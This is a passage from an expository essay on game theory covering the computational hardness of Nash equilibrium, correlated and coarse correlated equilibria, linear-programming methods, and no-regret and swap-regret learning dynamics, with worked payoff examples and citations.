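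Weakening the equilibrium requirement can guarantee that a solution exists without making it easy to compute. If payoffs are smooth but not concave, a game may have no pure equilibrium, but it always has a strategy profile at which no player can raise their payoff, to a first approximation, by slightly changing their own strategy. Ahunbay (2025) notes in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* that finding even an approximate version of such a profile is PPAD-hard.

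### Does hardness make an equilibrium implausible?

Some computer scientists conclude that Nash equilibrium is a poor prediction of behaviour. Hartline (2026) writes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that "if algorithms cannot find them, neither can individuals", since people and groups also turn inputs into outputs by some process. This argument assumes that people and markets cannot solve problems that are infeasible for computers, that no efficient algorithm for finding equilibria exists, and that the games people play are among the hard ones. It also assumes that the prediction is useful only if players are close to an equilibrium.

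The assumption about people and markets is plausible, and the one about algorithms is unproven but well supported. The weakest assumption is that the games people play are hard to solve. PPAD-completeness implies only that, if PPAD problems are hard, every efficient algorithm fails on some games. The games in the proofs are elaborate constructions. Chen and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm exists for two-player games with random payoffs. If each player has only ten strategies, a computer can find an equilibrium by trying every pair of sets of strategies the two players might use.

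Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that hard games are not isolated exceptions. Suppose an algorithm were fast on average for any game whose payoffs had been changed by small random errors. An equilibrium of the altered game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so the algorithm would also find approximate equilibria of the hard games, which would give an efficient randomised algorithm for all of PPAD. Unless such an algorithm exists, small random errors do not make the hard games easy. The result does not show that any particular market resembles a hard game.

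A Nash equilibrium is easy to compute in many familiar games, including zero-sum games and some potential games. In a potential game, whenever one player changes strategy, a single function of all the players' strategies changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Drivers choosing between roads that slow down with traffic play such a game. If players switch to better replies one at a time, the function rises at every step, so in a finite game they must reach a pure equilibrium. They reach it quickly if the full payoff table is small enough to write down. With many drivers and a large road network, the number of steps can be exponential, and finding a pure equilibrium can be as hard as any problem in a related class called PLS. If all the drivers share the same start and destination, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

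The difficulty of computing an equilibrium also matters little for most of the games with jumps described so far. The all-pay auction and price competition with unequal costs have equilibria you can write in one line, and the finite versions of the Sion–Wolfe game are zero-sum, so their equilibria are easy to compute.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that if the existence of Nash equilibria is relevant to economic debates, so is the difficulty of finding them. This is a fair objection to using Nash's theorem to argue that players in any game will settle into equilibrium, because no efficient process could take them there in every game. But an economist who predicts equilibrium in a particular auction only needs an equilibrium to be easy to find in that auction.

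Even when an efficient algorithm can compute an equilibrium, this does not show that players will reach one. As Roughgarden points out, people do not make decisions by solving linear programs, and when a game has several equilibria, it is also unclear which one to expect. The usual alternatives to Nash equilibrium allow the players' choices to be correlated, and a linear program can find such a solution even for the two-player games in which a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute.

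## Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise separately, so one player's choice carries no information about another's. Two looser solution concepts let a shared signal coordinate the players. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives private advice and wants to follow it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player wants to commit to following the advice before hearing it, even if they would sometimes rather disobey it afterwards.

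### Advice worth following

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. The game of chicken shows how it works. Two drivers approach a crossing from different streets, and each can yield or go.

| | Column: yield | Column: go |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the game's two pure equilibria, one driver goes and the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3. A driver then earns 14/3 on average from either yielding (6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3) or going (7 · 2/3). But both drivers go with probability 1/9, and then neither earns anything.

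Now suppose a mediator secretly rolls a die. On a 1 or 2, the mediator advises both drivers to yield. On a 3 or 4, the mediator advises the row driver to yield and the column driver to go, and on a 5 or 6, the reverse. Both drivers know this procedure, but each hears only their own advice.

A driver who hears "go" knows that the other heard "yield", so going earns 7 and yielding only 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding then earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers do best by following the advice, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than 14/3.

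The advice has to be private. If the mediator announced the whole plan, the drivers would not follow a plan for both to yield, because each would choose to go after learning that the other was about to yield. Public announcements can only lead the drivers to one of the game's Nash equilibria, where their payoffs add up to at most 28/3. With private advice, the payoffs add up to 10.

In general, let p(s) be the probability that the mediator draws the profile s. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of strategies a and b,

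Σ p(a, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' strategies s₋ᵢ. The left side is what player i loses by playing b whenever the advice is a, weighted by how often that happens.

The players do not need a mediator if they can observe suitable signals. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, describe such signals in Aumann's original example, a larger game that contains this one. A device produces A, B or C with equal probability. The row player learns only whether the result is A, and the column player only whether it is C. If each player goes when their own letter comes up and yields otherwise, the outcomes have the same probabilities as with the die.

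Any arrangement of private signals can be translated into advice in this way. Yielding is a driver's best choice after each signal that leads the driver to yield, so it is still best if the driver learns only that one of those signals occurred.

Aumann (1987) argues in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that rational players must end up in a correlated equilibrium. The argument assumes it is common knowledge that every player maximises their expected payoff, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It also assumes a common prior, so that players' beliefs differ only because they have different information. Players need not randomise deliberately, because the probabilities can describe each player's uncertainty about the others. The common prior is a strong assumption, but the argument does not need the Nash equilibrium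 requirement that players predict one another correctly.

### Signing up before hearing the advice

Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, studied a wider class of correlation schemes, which includes Aumann's. Each player decides in advance whether to sign up. Players who sign up commit themselves to whatever strategy the mediator draws for them. A player who refuses must choose a strategy without hearing any advice, while the others carry out theirs. The distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by refusing when everyone else signs up. Formally, for every player i and every fixed strategy b,

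Σ p(s) [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over all profiles s. In games with a continuum of strategies, expected values replace the sums.

Forges and Ray reproduce an example from Moulin and Vial's paper:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Bottom always gives the row player less than top, and middle always gives the column player less than left, so neither player would follow advice to play those strategies. Once both are removed, top always gives the row player more than middle, and left always gives the column player more than right. The only correlated equilibrium, and so the only Nash equilibrium, is top and left, where each player's payoff is 3.

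Suppose instead that a mediator picks top-left, middle-middle or bottom-right with probability 1/3 each. A row player who commits to following the mediator expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. One who refuses expects 8/3 from playing top or middle and 1 from playing bottom. The column player faces the same payoffs in a different order, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a column player who hears "middle" expects 2 from obeying and 4 from playing left.

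Improvements of this kind also occur in economic models. Forges and Ray cite work by Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta on a class of two-player games that includes models of duopoly and public goods. In these games, correlated equilibrium offers nothing beyond Nash equilibrium, but coarse correlated equilibria can give the players considerably higher payoffs.

### How the three solutions are related

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator draws each player's strategy independently from their equilibrium mixture, a player learns nothing about the others' strategies from the advice. Each strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the others' mixtures, so the player has no reason to deviate from the advice.

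Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. For a fixed alternative b, adding up the correlated equilibrium inequalities over all the strategies a that the mediator might advise gives the coarse inequality for b. If a player never gains by switching to b after receiving advice, they cannot gain by ignoring the advice and always playing b.

Neither statement holds in reverse. The die in the chicken game gives a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, since the drivers' choices depend on each other. Moulin and Vial's lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. Hartline notes that the three kinds of equilibrium coincide when the players choose independently. The coarse inequality then reduces to the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

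The two correlated notions also coincide when every player has two strategies, whatever the number of players. Suppose a player's strategies are a and b. Following the mediator and always playing b lead to different choices only when the mediator draws a. So the coarse inequality for b holds exactly when the player does not gain by switching to b after being advised to play a.

With a third strategy, a player who always plays b ignores advice to play either of the other two, and the gain from ignoring one recommendation can be smaller than the loss from ignoring the other. In Moulin and Vial's game, a column player who refuses the mediator's advice and plays left gains 2 when the mediator would have drawn middle but loses 6 when the mediator would have drawn right.

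In two-player zero-sum games, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria give the same payoffs as Nash equilibria. Each player could refuse to follow the mediator and play a mixed strategy that guarantees the value of the game, so neither accepts less, and because one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more. The three notions also allow the same frequencies for each player's strategies, but not the same joint distributions, so Hartline's statement that they coincide in such games is true only of payoffs and individual frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a mediator makes both players choose the same strategy, picking each of the three with probability 1/3. Every round is a tie, and a player who refuses also expects 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock would switch to paper.

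Every finite game has a coarse correlated equilibrium because it has a Nash equilibrium, but one can also prove this without Nash's theorem. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* gives such a proof for correlated equilibrium, and MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) simplifies it for coarse correlated equilibrium. The simplified proof needs only the fact that a finite zero-sum game has a value.

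In a zero-sum game between the mediator and an inspector, the mediator picks a profile and the inspector names one player and one fixed strategy. The mediator pays the inspector whatever that player would gain by switching from the profile to the named strategy. If the mediator knows the inspector's mixed strategy, the mediator can draw each player's strategy independently, with the same probabilities that the inspector uses for that player. The named strategy then has the same distribution as the one it replaces, so the average gain is 0. The inspector therefore cannot guarantee more than 0. Because the game has a value, the mediator has a single mixed strategy that holds the inspector to 0 or less, whichever player and strategy the inspector names. This mixed strategy is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

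### Linear programs

To find either kind of correlated equilibrium, we treat the probability of each profile as an unknown. The probabilities must be non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy the inequalities above. These conditions are all linear because the payoffs are fixed numbers, so a linear program can find a solution.

Suppose two players have 100 strategies each. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 strategy profiles. Coarse correlated equilibrium requires one inequality for each player and each fixed strategy, or 200 in all. Correlated equilibrium requires one for each player, each recommended strategy and each alternative to it, or 2 × 100 × 99 = 19,800 in all. Ordinary software can easily solve both linear programs.

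A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently, so the program would have to multiply unknowns together and would no longer be linear. Finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even with two players. Because of independence, the average of two Nash equilibria may not be a Nash equilibrium. In the chicken game, for example, a traffic light that picks each of the two pure equilibria with equal probability produces a correlated equilibrium that two drivers randomising separately could not.

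A linear program can also find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but the same problem is NP-hard for Nash equilibria. In the chicken game's best correlated equilibrium, both drivers yield half the time and each driver goes alone a quarter of the time, which pays 5.25 each. If both yielded any more often, a driver who heard "yield" would prefer to go. In Moulin and Vial's game, the best coarse correlated equilibrium picks middle-middle or bottom-right with equal probability. It pays 4.5 each, and no outcome in the table has a higher total.

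According to *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026), if three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium improves on it, except in knife-edge cases. This holds for a wide range of objectives, including total payoff.

### Games with many players

With many players, the linear program becomes too large to write down. If 100 players have 10 strategies each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ profiles. The payoff table is just as large, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in its size is no help. But many large games have short descriptions. If drivers choose between roads, for example, it is enough to list how the delay on each road depends on the number of drivers using it.

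Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for many such games. It uses the fact that every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one unknown for each inequality in the original and one inequality for each unknown. In the example with 100 players, the dual has only about 100 × 10² = 10,000 unknowns, but 10¹⁰⁰ inequalities. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can handle the dual without listing its inequalities, because it proposes one candidate solution at a time and needs only a quick way to show why each one fails.

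Because a correlated equilibrium exists, the dual has no solution. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the ellipsoid method on it anyway and call this "ellipsoid against hope". To show why each candidate solution fails, they construct a distribution in which the players randomise independently. After a manageable number of steps, the method has ruled out every candidate, and a weighted mixture of these distributions is a correlated equilibrium. A mediator can pick one of the distributions at random according to the weights, then draw each player's strategy from it separately.

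The algorithm needs a fast way to compute expected payoffs when players randomise independently. For the road game, one can add the drivers one at a time and update the probability of each possible number of drivers on a road. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found similar fast methods for games on networks, where each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours, and for several other types of game.

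Their algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for most of the games they studied. The problem is easy when each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many others choose each strategy, or when the game is played on a network that is close to a tree.

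The original algorithm could fail to find an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, gave a version that always finds one. In games played in several steps, such as poker, a strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise, so even one player's list of strategies can be too long to write down. Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, extended the method to these games.

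### Equilibria made of dominated strategies

The main objection to coarse correlated equilibrium is that it can include play that no sensible person would choose. Suppose two friends each gain 1 if they meet, at either A or B, and nothing otherwise. Each can take a direct route or a scenic one, which lowers that friend's payoff by 0.1. A mediator tosses a coin and sends both friends to A or both to B, always by the scenic route.

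A friend who signs up earns 0.9. A friend who refuses has to pick a place without knowing how the coin landed, so they meet the other only half the time and earn at most 0.5. Since signing up is better, the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But both friends always play strictly dominated strategies, because taking the direct route to the same place would earn 0.1 more whatever the other friend did.

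The example adapts a game from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*. The scenic route could lower each friend's payoff by up to 0.5 and the plan would still be an equilibrium, because a friend who refuses the plan avoids the scenic route but also loses the information about where to meet, which is worth 0.5. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, also warn that coarse correlated equilibria can contain "highly non-rational strategies".

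One reply is that players may have to commit in advance. If the friends hand the trip over to a driver who follows the mediator's plan, they can't change the route later, and accepting the whole plan is rational if the alternative is to guess. Committing to dominated strategies can even benefit everyone. In Moulin and Vial's game, two of the three outcomes in the lottery involve a dominated strategy, and these two raise the average payoff from 3 to 4. But this reply does not explain why the mediator would offer the scenic plan when the definition also allows the same plan by the direct route, which gives each friend a payoff of 1.

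It is also unclear whether people would commit to such a lottery. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, tested this in a laboratory with a version of Moulin and Vial's game in which 5 replaces each 7. The lottery paid each player £3.33 on average, compared with £3 in the Nash equilibrium. Both players committed to it in only 31 of 480 pairings, and both refused in 305. Individual players also committed less often as the 20 rounds went on. The results were similar when the same pairs played together throughout and when the payoffs were different.

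A player who commits gains £0.67 over the best refusal if the other player also commits, but loses £1.33 if the other refuses and plays the Nash strategy. This dependence on the other player explains the players' choices better than risk aversion alone, since people who faced the same lottery as an individual choice against a sure £3 tended to take it.

In another part of the experiment, the computer only gave advice, and players could ignore it. When it recommended the Nash equilibrium, 145 of 163 pairs played it. When it recommended one of the other two outcomes, 212 of 317 pairs still played the Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray report a similar pattern in an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich with the game of chicken. Players followed about 75 percent of the recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53 percent of those that did not.

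The other reply to the objection is to require a correlated equilibrium. A player who hears a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it will never play a strictly dominated strategy, so this rules out the scenic route. The extra inequalities are easy to handle in a two-player game, and some learning rules lead to correlated equilibrium. But requiring it also rules out plans that would benefit everyone if the players could commit to them. In Moulin and Vial's game, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

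## What players reach when they learn from experience

Players who play the same game many times can correlate their choices without a mediator, because each reacts to their shared history of play. If every player adapts well enough, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, and under a stricter standard of adaptation it approaches a correlated equilibrium. Hartline describes this link as well accepted among computer scientists. No result this general holds for Nash equilibrium, which is the main reason to think the looser equilibria describe real players better.

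### Regret

Suppose players repeat a game for T rounds, and let sᵗ be the profile they play in round t. Player i's average regret is

max over b of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)].

Average regret is how much more per round the player would have earned by using the best single strategy b throughout, if the others had still done what they did. Suppose a commuter averages 40 minutes over 100 trips, some by motorway and some by back roads. On the same days, always taking the motorway would have averaged 37 minutes and always taking the back roads 42, so the commuter's average regret is 3 minutes. The comparison does not account for how the others would have reacted to a different choice. Regret can be negative if the player switched at the right times.

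A no-regret rule has average regret that tends to zero whatever the other players do. Always choosing the strategy with the highest total payoff so far does not guarantee this. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice and win every round. The player then loses 1 per round, while playing the better of heads or tails throughout would at least have broken even, so the average regret is at least 1. Hartline shows that every rule without randomness fails in this way.

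### The Hedge rule

Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is the best-known no-regret rule. It assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the player can work out after each round what every strategy would have earned. With K strategies and a learning rate η, it works as follows:

1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
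3. After the round, multiply each strategy's weight by e^(ηu), where u is what that strategy would have earned. Then return to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.2 and the player has two strategies, which would have earned totals of 6 and 4 so far. The player chooses the better one with probability 0.6. If its lead grew from 2 to 20, the probability would be 0.98.

To bound the regret, we follow the total weight, which starts at K. If the best single strategy would have earned B in total, the final total weight is at least e^(ηB), because that strategy's weight alone is that large. In each round, the total weight grows by a factor equal to the average of e^(ηu) over the player's own probabilities. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(ηm + η²/8), where m is the player's expected payoff in that round. If the player's expected payoffs add up to H, then

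e^(ηB) ≤ K · e^(ηH + η²T/8), and so B − H ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln K / T) makes the two terms on the right equal. Dividing by T then gives an average regret of at most √(ln K / (2T)).

With 100 strategies and a learning rate of 0.2, about 920 rounds are enough to bring the average regret down to 0.05. With a million strategies, about 2,800 rounds are enough. Many textbook proofs use a looser constant. The bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is twice as large, so it would require about 3,700 rounds with 100 strategies. A player who does not know T in advance can lower the learning rate as the rounds go by. The worst-case bound in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) is then √(ln K / T), which doubles the original figures of 920 and 2,800 rounds.

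Players who see only their own payoff need far more experience. They can still use a version of Hedge if they sometimes experiment and divide each observed payoff by the probability with which they chose that strategy, to make up for the rounds in which they did not try it. Hartline quotes a regret bound of 2.63√(K ln K / T) for this method. With 100 strategies, the bound falls to 0.05 only after about 1.3 million rounds.

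### From small regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose that after T rounds every player's average regret is at most ε, and let p(s) be the share of rounds in which they played the profile s. For every player i and every fixed strategy b,

Σ p(s) [uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] = (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)] ≤ ε.

The two sums are equal because they add the same numbers, grouped by profile on the left and by round on the right. The inequality is the assumption about regret. With ε = 0, this is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the record of play is an approximate one. A mediator could carry it out by picking a past round at random and telling each player to repeat their choice from that round, and nobody could gain more than ε by refusing in advance to take part.

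The proof works in both directions, so a record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret. It also holds for any number of players, so if each has 100 strategies and uses Hedge for 920 rounds, their record is close to a 0.05-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The record is only close because the bound applies to expected payoffs, and randomness in the actual draws adds an error that shrinks over time.

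The record of play can approach an equilibrium even if the players never settle down. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each player loses 6 in a tie. Suppose the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors, and they take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last choice. The second player switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors, and the first to rock, which returns them to the start. They repeat this cycle forever and never tie, so each earns 0 on average. The record approaches equal weight on the six pairs of choices, which is a correlated equilibrium. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player picks all three moves with equal probability, so they tie a third of the time and each has an expected payoff of −2.

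If no-regret players' mixed strategies stop changing, the players must be at a Nash equilibrium, because their choices are then independent and a coarse correlated equilibrium with independent choices is a Nash equilibrium. So players who learn separately can produce correlated play only if they keep changing their strategies. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for two-player games. It studies a learning method in which each player forecasts that the next round will resemble the last. Either the players come close to a Nash equilibrium at some point, or their average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which every deviation would lower the deviator's payoff by at least a fixed amount. In the second case, each player's total payoff exceeds what any fixed strategy would have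 earned, by a margin that grows steadily.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

A player without regret may still have missed an obvious improvement. In this game, adapted from Hartline, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the row player plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500, while the column player always chooses the strategy with the highest total so far. Hedge would do nearly the same, but shift more gradually. The column player earns 50 by playing left for the first 500 rounds and loses it over the next 50. Right then has the highest total, so the column player plays it for the remaining 450 rounds. The column player earns 0 overall, and no fixed strategy would have earned more. The row player earns 900, and would have earned the same by always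 playing down against these choices. Neither player has any regret, so the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

But the column player would have gained 450 by playing middle in each of the rounds in which they played right. Swap regret measures such missed gains. For every function f that replaces each strategy with some strategy, it asks how much more the player would have earned by following the replacements:

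max over f of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(f(sᵢᵗ), s₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)].

If every player's swap regret tends to zero, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The proof is the same as before, except that it groups the rounds by the player's own choice, which stands in for the mediator's advice. A player without swap regret is also harder to manipulate. In the example, the row player averages 0.9 per round, but could not average more than 0 by announcing a fixed mixture in advance. Hartline shows that against a player whose swap regret vanishes, the row player cannot do better in the long run than by announcing the best fixed mixture.

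Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, showed that simple rules achieve this. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, called regret matching, a player who has just played a calculates, for each alternative b, how much more they would have earned on average so far by playing b every time they played a. In the next round, they switch to each b with a probability proportional to that gain, if it is positive, and play a again with the remaining probability.

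Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general method that turns any no-regret rule into one without swap regret. With Hedge, the player runs one copy for each strategy, and each copy recommends a mixture. The player then chooses probabilities such that drawing a strategy directly gives the same result as drawing a copy with those probabilities and following its recommendation. Each copy's payoffs are weighted by how often the player uses its strategy, so its regret measures what the player could have gained by replacing that strategy. With 100 strategies, the method needs roughly a hundred times as many rounds as Hedge.

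In late 2023, two groups independently removed most of this burden for games with very many strategies. In *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023), Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues run d copies of a no-regret rule at different speeds and play the average of their recommendations. The fastest copy updates every round, the next every M rounds, the next every M² rounds, and so on. Each copy restarts whenever the next slower one updates.

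A slower copy's recommendation is fixed between two updates, so no replacement of its strategies can beat the best single strategy over that period. The next faster copy does nearly as well as that single strategy, because it has little regret. Swapping one copy's choices can therefore gain at most about the difference between the next copy's payoff and its own. These differences mostly cancel when summed over all the copies. If M rounds reduce ordinary regret to ε, then Mᵈ rounds reduce swap regret to ε + 1/d.

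With 100 strategies and a target of 0.5, this takes 37⁴, or about 1.9 million rounds, while Blum and Mansour's bound requires only about 7,400. With a trillion strategies, though, the new method needs about 2.4 billion rounds and Blum and Mansour's about 440 trillion. In *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) found a very similar algorithm and proved that slow convergence is unavoidable unless the number of rounds is comparable to the number of strategies. With fewer rounds, swap regret can fall only about as fast as 1/ln T, so halving it means squaring the number of rounds. Dagan and colleagues' version also works with infinitely many strategies, as long as some no-regret rule exists for them.

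### What the impossibility results exclude

A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Hedge and regret matching are uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) considered uncoupled rules under which strategies change smoothly and without randomness, with changes that depend only on the current strategies. They found a game with a single equilibrium such that no such rule leads to equilibrium in every game with nearly the same payoffs. To count as leading to equilibrium, a rule must make small displacements from the equilibrium die away at a steady rate.

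One of their examples has three players, each with two strategies. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three mix half and half. If we raise player 3's payoff for one kind of mismatch from 1 to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of choosing one of the strategies rises from 0.5 to about 0.524, which keeps player 3 indifferent. The other two players still mix half and half.

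A rule that always leads to equilibrium must keep the players at an equilibrium once they reach it. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games and does not know player 3's, so in the original game too, player 1 must stay at 0.524 while the others are at 0.5. The same holds for every probability near 0.5, so player 1 has no tendency to return to 0.5, and by symmetry neither do the others. For an equilibrium to attract nearby strategies, the effects of each player's displacement on that player's own movement must add up to a negative number. Here they add up to zero, so some displacements do not die away.

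The theorem still allows uncoupled rules to reach Nash equilibrium in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, as Hart and Mas-Colell note. Memory also helps players reach equilibrium in some games. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), Toonsi and Shamma let players keep track of extra quantities besides their current strategies. For any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all their strategies with positive probability, some rule of this kind leads players to that equilibrium if they start near it. But every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) extends the positive result to further classes of rules.

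The theorem of Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, applies even if players know everyone's payoffs. It concerns this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game's equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. From top and left, the row player can shift gradually to bottom, then the column player to middle, the row player to middle, the column player to right, the row player to top, and the column player back to left. Every profile along the way is an equilibrium.

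Milionis and colleagues call a learning rule convergent if it is continuous, keeps players at any equilibrium they start from, and has a quantity that falls whenever the players are not in equilibrium and is constant along the loop of equilibria. Such a rule would continuously contract the whole space of mixed strategies, which has no hole, onto the loop, which has one. A contraction of this kind cannot create a hole, so no convergent rule exists for this game. The result extends to approximate equilibria in games with slightly different payoffs, if the rule must also keep players at any approximate equilibrium they start from.

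The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness, and it depends on the game being degenerate. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy has more pure best replies than pure strategies in its mix. Here, for example, left is a single pure strategy with two best replies, top and bottom. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and Milionis and colleagues give a convergent rule for each of them, in which the players pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. The players must compute the equilibrium first.

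Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle to learning an equilibrium is computational. They show that if a given line contains an equilibrium, one can be found quickly. A single step of the straight-line rule reveals such a line, so computing that step is as hard as finding an equilibrium. They conjecture that, unless PPAD problems are easy, no rule whose steps are easy to compute always converges to equilibrium, even if it is allowed exponentially many steps. The conjecture remains open, and they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

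### Slow searches that do reach Nash equilibrium

Randomized learning rules can reach approximate Nash equilibrium with very little information. In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) describe a player who draws actions from the same mixture throughout a day. Occasionally the player gets distracted and picks an action uniformly at random instead. At the end of the day, the player compares each action's average payoff during the distractions with the average payoff the rest of the time. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new mixture at random from a fine grid, where every mixture has some chance of being picked. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

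Foster and Young proved that if two players follow this rule with suitable settings in any finite game, then at any sufficiently late time they are playing an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. Neither player needs to know that the other exists. The players eventually find a near-equilibrium by random search, and they stay there much longer than they took to find it because they change strategies only when they see a clear gain. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one.

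Other versions give the players more information. In Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), players hold a hypothesis about their opponents, reply to it almost optimally, and replace it when it fails a statistical test. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random need to remember only the last two rounds to reach a pure equilibrium, if the game has one.

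These procedures do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because they use randomness, and most also use memory. But they are slow. If two players have ten actions each and choose probabilities in steps of 0.1, each has 92,378 mixtures, which makes about 8.5 billion pairs to search. Hart and Mansour proved in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that, in general, the number of steps uncoupled players need to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players, whereas they can reach a correlated equilibrium far faster. Even with two players, as Peng and Rubinstein recount, reaching an approximate Nash equilibrium can require the players to exchange nearly as much information as the whole payoff table contains.

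### Does this describe real players?

The case for coarse correlated equilibrium as a realistic prediction rests on the premises that players adapt to experience, that their regret becomes small as a result, and that we want to predict the long-run average of their play. When every player's regret is small, this average is approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The premise that players adapt is plausible for decisions they repeat often, such as daily prices or bids for online advertising. Hartline reports that regular advertisers' bids move in cycles, appear to come from algorithms, and do not look like equilibrium bids for a single auction. The premise does not cover one-time decisions, such as where to build a factory, and it requires the game to stay roughly the same. Xu and Zhao point out that if the players or payoffs keep changing, even the best fixed strategy may be a poor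 one, so a player with no regret may still be doing badly.

İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, object that competitors do not try to become predictable. A rock-paper-scissors player who plays each move with equal probability cannot be exploited, but is unlikely to win a tournament against ten opponents, and would do better to guess their habits and mislead them. This is a stronger objection to Nash equilibrium than to the no-regret argument, which does not require anyone's strategy to settle down. They also cite experiments in which Nash equilibrium described people's behaviour badly even in simple games, but these do not show that people have low regret.

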